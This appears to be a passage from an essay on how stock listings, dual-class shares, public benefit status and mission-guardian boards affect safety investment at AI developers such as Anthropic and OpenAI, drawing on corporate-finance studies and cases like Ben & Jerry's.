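Customers also pay for reliability, so some safety work helps sell the product. Veeva, a listed company that sells software to drug companies, became a public benefit corporation with the support of 99% of its shareholders, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*. Its executives thought the change would make customers trust it more as it moved into managing clinical trials and monitoring drug safety. Its general counsel did not think the change sacrificed financial performance.

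But customers pay mostly to avoid failures that would hurt them. A bank will pay for a model that does not delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Some safety commitments could even drive customers away. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reports.

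Shareholders would bear most of the losses from accidents short of a catastrophe, so they have a selfish reason to fund prevention. The invented developer spends $1.2 billion a year on safety research. If a serious incident would take 5% off its $1.5 trillion value, or $75 billion, the research pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an incident by at least 1.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change of that size, so a manager who wants to cut the budget can sincerely believe that the research achieves less.

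New capital should also help, but Anthropic was not short of money. The $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before the company's IPO would cover the six-week delay in the example more than a hundred times. Extra cash helps more when a developer might otherwise run out of money, and even with more cash, a developer cannot immediately get chips that suppliers have not yet made.

### What a listing adds to existing pressures

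Private AI developers already face pressure to pursue profit from powerful employees, suppliers and partners who hold a large stake in their future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these groups "superstakeholders" and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to resist ordinary shareholders but left themselves exposed to superstakeholders. AI developers depend on these groups more than most start-ups do, because skilled researchers are scarce and only a few technology companies can supply enough computing power. The chapter's main example is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 with the backing of Microsoft and most of the staff.

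Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite Gad Weiss's work on how this pressure operates. Venture investors provide money in stages, so they can use the next payment to push a developer to give safety a lower priority. Technology partners can use their influence similarly, and a founder who is hard to replace can resist a focus on safety. Fried and Reiter add that if one developer gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, competitors without such a mission will rush to take it.

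A listing does not change a competitor's release date, so it adds little to this last pressure. It could either ease or increase the pressure from fundraising. A listed developer can sell shares to thousands of investors, so no single investor can hold up its funding. But a private developer can show a few large investors confidential test results and explain at length why a model is late, while a listed one has to persuade investors every quarter using only what it publishes. In Stein's model, managers gain less from cutting good projects when investors can see the cuts, so well-informed private investors may tolerate a safety delay better than public shareholders would.

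A listing would probably have its largest effect through employees' shares. Once employees can sell on any trading day, they have more reason to care about the current price, as chief executives seem to when their shares vest. At Anthropic this matters for control as well as morale, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Selling shares could also make some employees more independent. A researcher who has already sold hers can object to a rushed release, or resign over it, without risking her savings.

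### Control shares and long-term investment

Founders often try to resist market pressure by keeping control shares, which carry extra votes or board rights. Over 40% of American IPOs in 2025 involved two classes of shares with different voting rights, according to *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026).

Dual-class shares seem to reduce market pressure. *Growth opportunities, short-term market pressure, and dual-class share structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) compared companies with two classes of shares to similar companies with one. The dual-class companies had fewer short-term institutional investors, attracted fewer analysts and were less likely to be taken over. They also had faster sales growth and spent more on research, but the share structure may not be the cause, because founders with ambitious research plans may be the ones who insist on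 keeping control.

Kim and colleagues handle this selection problem better by studying companies that changed their share structure. Their data cover 1971 to 2022 and include 186 companies that introduced a second class of shares and 224 that merged two classes into one. They compare each group with companies that kept their existing structure.

In the year a company introduced control shares, its Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison companies. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that is about $210 million of extra market value. The gain lasted about five years and had essentially disappeared after ten. Patent output, measured by later citations, rose and stayed higher after companies introduced control shares, and fell and stayed lower after companies gave them up.

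The two groups had followed similar paths before the change, so it is less likely that control shares merely coincided with an improvement already under way. The economists also compared companies on different stock exchanges. Until 1986, the New York Stock Exchange did not let companies introduce a second class of shares, while two other American exchanges did. Takeover threats were growing everywhere, so the companies bound by the New York rule indicate roughly what would have happened without control shares. Compared with them, 22 companies on the other exchanges gained about 0.28 in Tobin's Q. The sample is small, but the result is close to the main one.

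Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which shareholders cannot promise to keep a founder once she has done the hard work. A founder who expects to be replaced puts in less effort, and control shares remove that fear. But the shares also let her run the company increasingly for her own benefit, which eventually cancels the gain for other shareholders. Consistent with this, investment at older companies with control shares responded less to investment opportunities when sales growth was low, which suggests that founders were protecting projects they should have closed.

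The behavior that study treats as a fault could be useful for safety. A founder who refuses to close an unprofitable laboratory costs shareholders money, but if the laboratory does safety research, keeping it open may protect everyone else. This depends on whether the founder makes safety a priority. Meta's founder has had voting control throughout, and the company still received a D for safety.

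Evidence from rule changes also favors control shares, at least in the long run. Lel, Netter and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, found that share prices rose on news that made it harder for companies to have two classes of shares and fell on news that made it easier. But the reaction varied, and investors seemed to view such shares positively at research-intensive and well-governed companies. In the long run, bans led to lower research output, company value and profitability, and Lel and colleagues conclude that control shares raise valuations and help innovation. However, *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (2018) notes that studies disagree on whether takeover defenses, a broader category that includes control shares, help or harm innovation.

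All of this evidence concerns inventions that a company can hope to sell. Safety research may produce few patents, and a founder gains less from it personally. Anthropic's arrangement is also unusual, so the average effect of ordinary control shares is only a rough guide to its effect.

### What public benefit status protects

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but the law does not specify how they should balance their shareholders' interests against everyone else's. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) conclude in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* that nothing guarantees that such a company will behave differently from an ordinary one. Delaware requires the company to report to its shareholders only every two years, and the company does not have to publish the report.

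Public benefit status does not seem to deter private investors. Chen and Mezzanotti identified more than 6,000 public benefit corporations registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. Among start-ups, 11.2% of public benefit corporations raised venture capital within three years of being founded, compared with 5.6% of ordinary companies. Nearly 80% of the venture-backed companies that converted to the status did so after their first venture investment, when investors could usually have vetoed the change. Demand from investors with social goals explains part of the gap. Funds that declared such goals were more likely to invest, and investment fell in states that restricted public pension funds from considering social goals.

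A developer can therefore become a public benefit corporation without losing access to money, but this does not show that it spends the money more patiently. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) covers all 19 public benefit corporations that had listed by the end of 2023, excluding those that listed by merging with a shell company. It compares each with 20 ordinary companies of similar size that had been listed for as long. The two groups' scores for environmental, social and governance performance did not differ significantly. However, a sample of only 19 public benefit corporations could easily miss a moderate difference, and these scores are a crude measure of how a company behaves.

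Dammann also read the companies' charters. A Delaware company can drop its public benefit status by amending its charter, and only four of the 19 required more than a simple majority of votes to do so. Thirteen of the other 15 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a rule but didn't apply it to the public benefit status. Nine companies had control shares, which can protect the status for as long as the founders want it.

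### Weaker shareholders in Nevada

Freeing directors from shareholders might make long-term investment worse. In *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy*, Bennett, Stulz and Wang studied a 2017 Nevada law that weakened directors' accountability to shareholders, comparing changes at affected companies with changes at companies the law did not cover. The Nevada companies lost more than 4% of their value, as measured by Tobin's Q, made worse acquisitions, got less out of their capital and research spending, and received lower ratings for environmental and social performance. *The Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that capital investment also became largely unresponsive to Tobin's Q, which suggests that managers had stopped directing money to the best projects.

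The Enterprise Engagement Alliance, which promotes stakeholder capitalism, objects that conservative lawmakers designed the law to attract companies to Nevada, not to serve other stakeholders. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the study to dismiss public benefit corporations, because the law gave directors more freedom without giving them a mission, and it applied to companies that had not asked for one. Chen and Mezzanotti similarly say that a structure that harms the typical company may suit those that choose it. The study is still a warning that directors who answer less to shareholders do not automatically become more patient or more careful.

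### Guardians who do too little or too much

Some companies go further and appoint people whose job is to put a mission ahead of investors' profits. Fried and Reiter know of only three that have done so where the mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Critics usually argue that such guardians will do too little because they cannot resist the pressure to raise money and keep staff happy. Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

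When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give a self-appointing board power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided to stop sales through its Israeli licensee. After boycotts, lawsuits and heavy losses for Unilever's shareholders, Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream, against the board's wishes. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman similarly, since he returned and many of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left, some to start potential competitors.

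At both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the board's formal powers were not enough when the people funding the company refused to go along. Two failures are too few to show that such boards generally backfire, and a dispute at an ice cream company is weak evidence about decisions on dangerous models. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

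Before its listing, Anthropic had let its shareholders remove its trust's guardians by a large majority vote, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". This made the company safer to invest in, but guardians who blocked a very profitable model could be removed for it.
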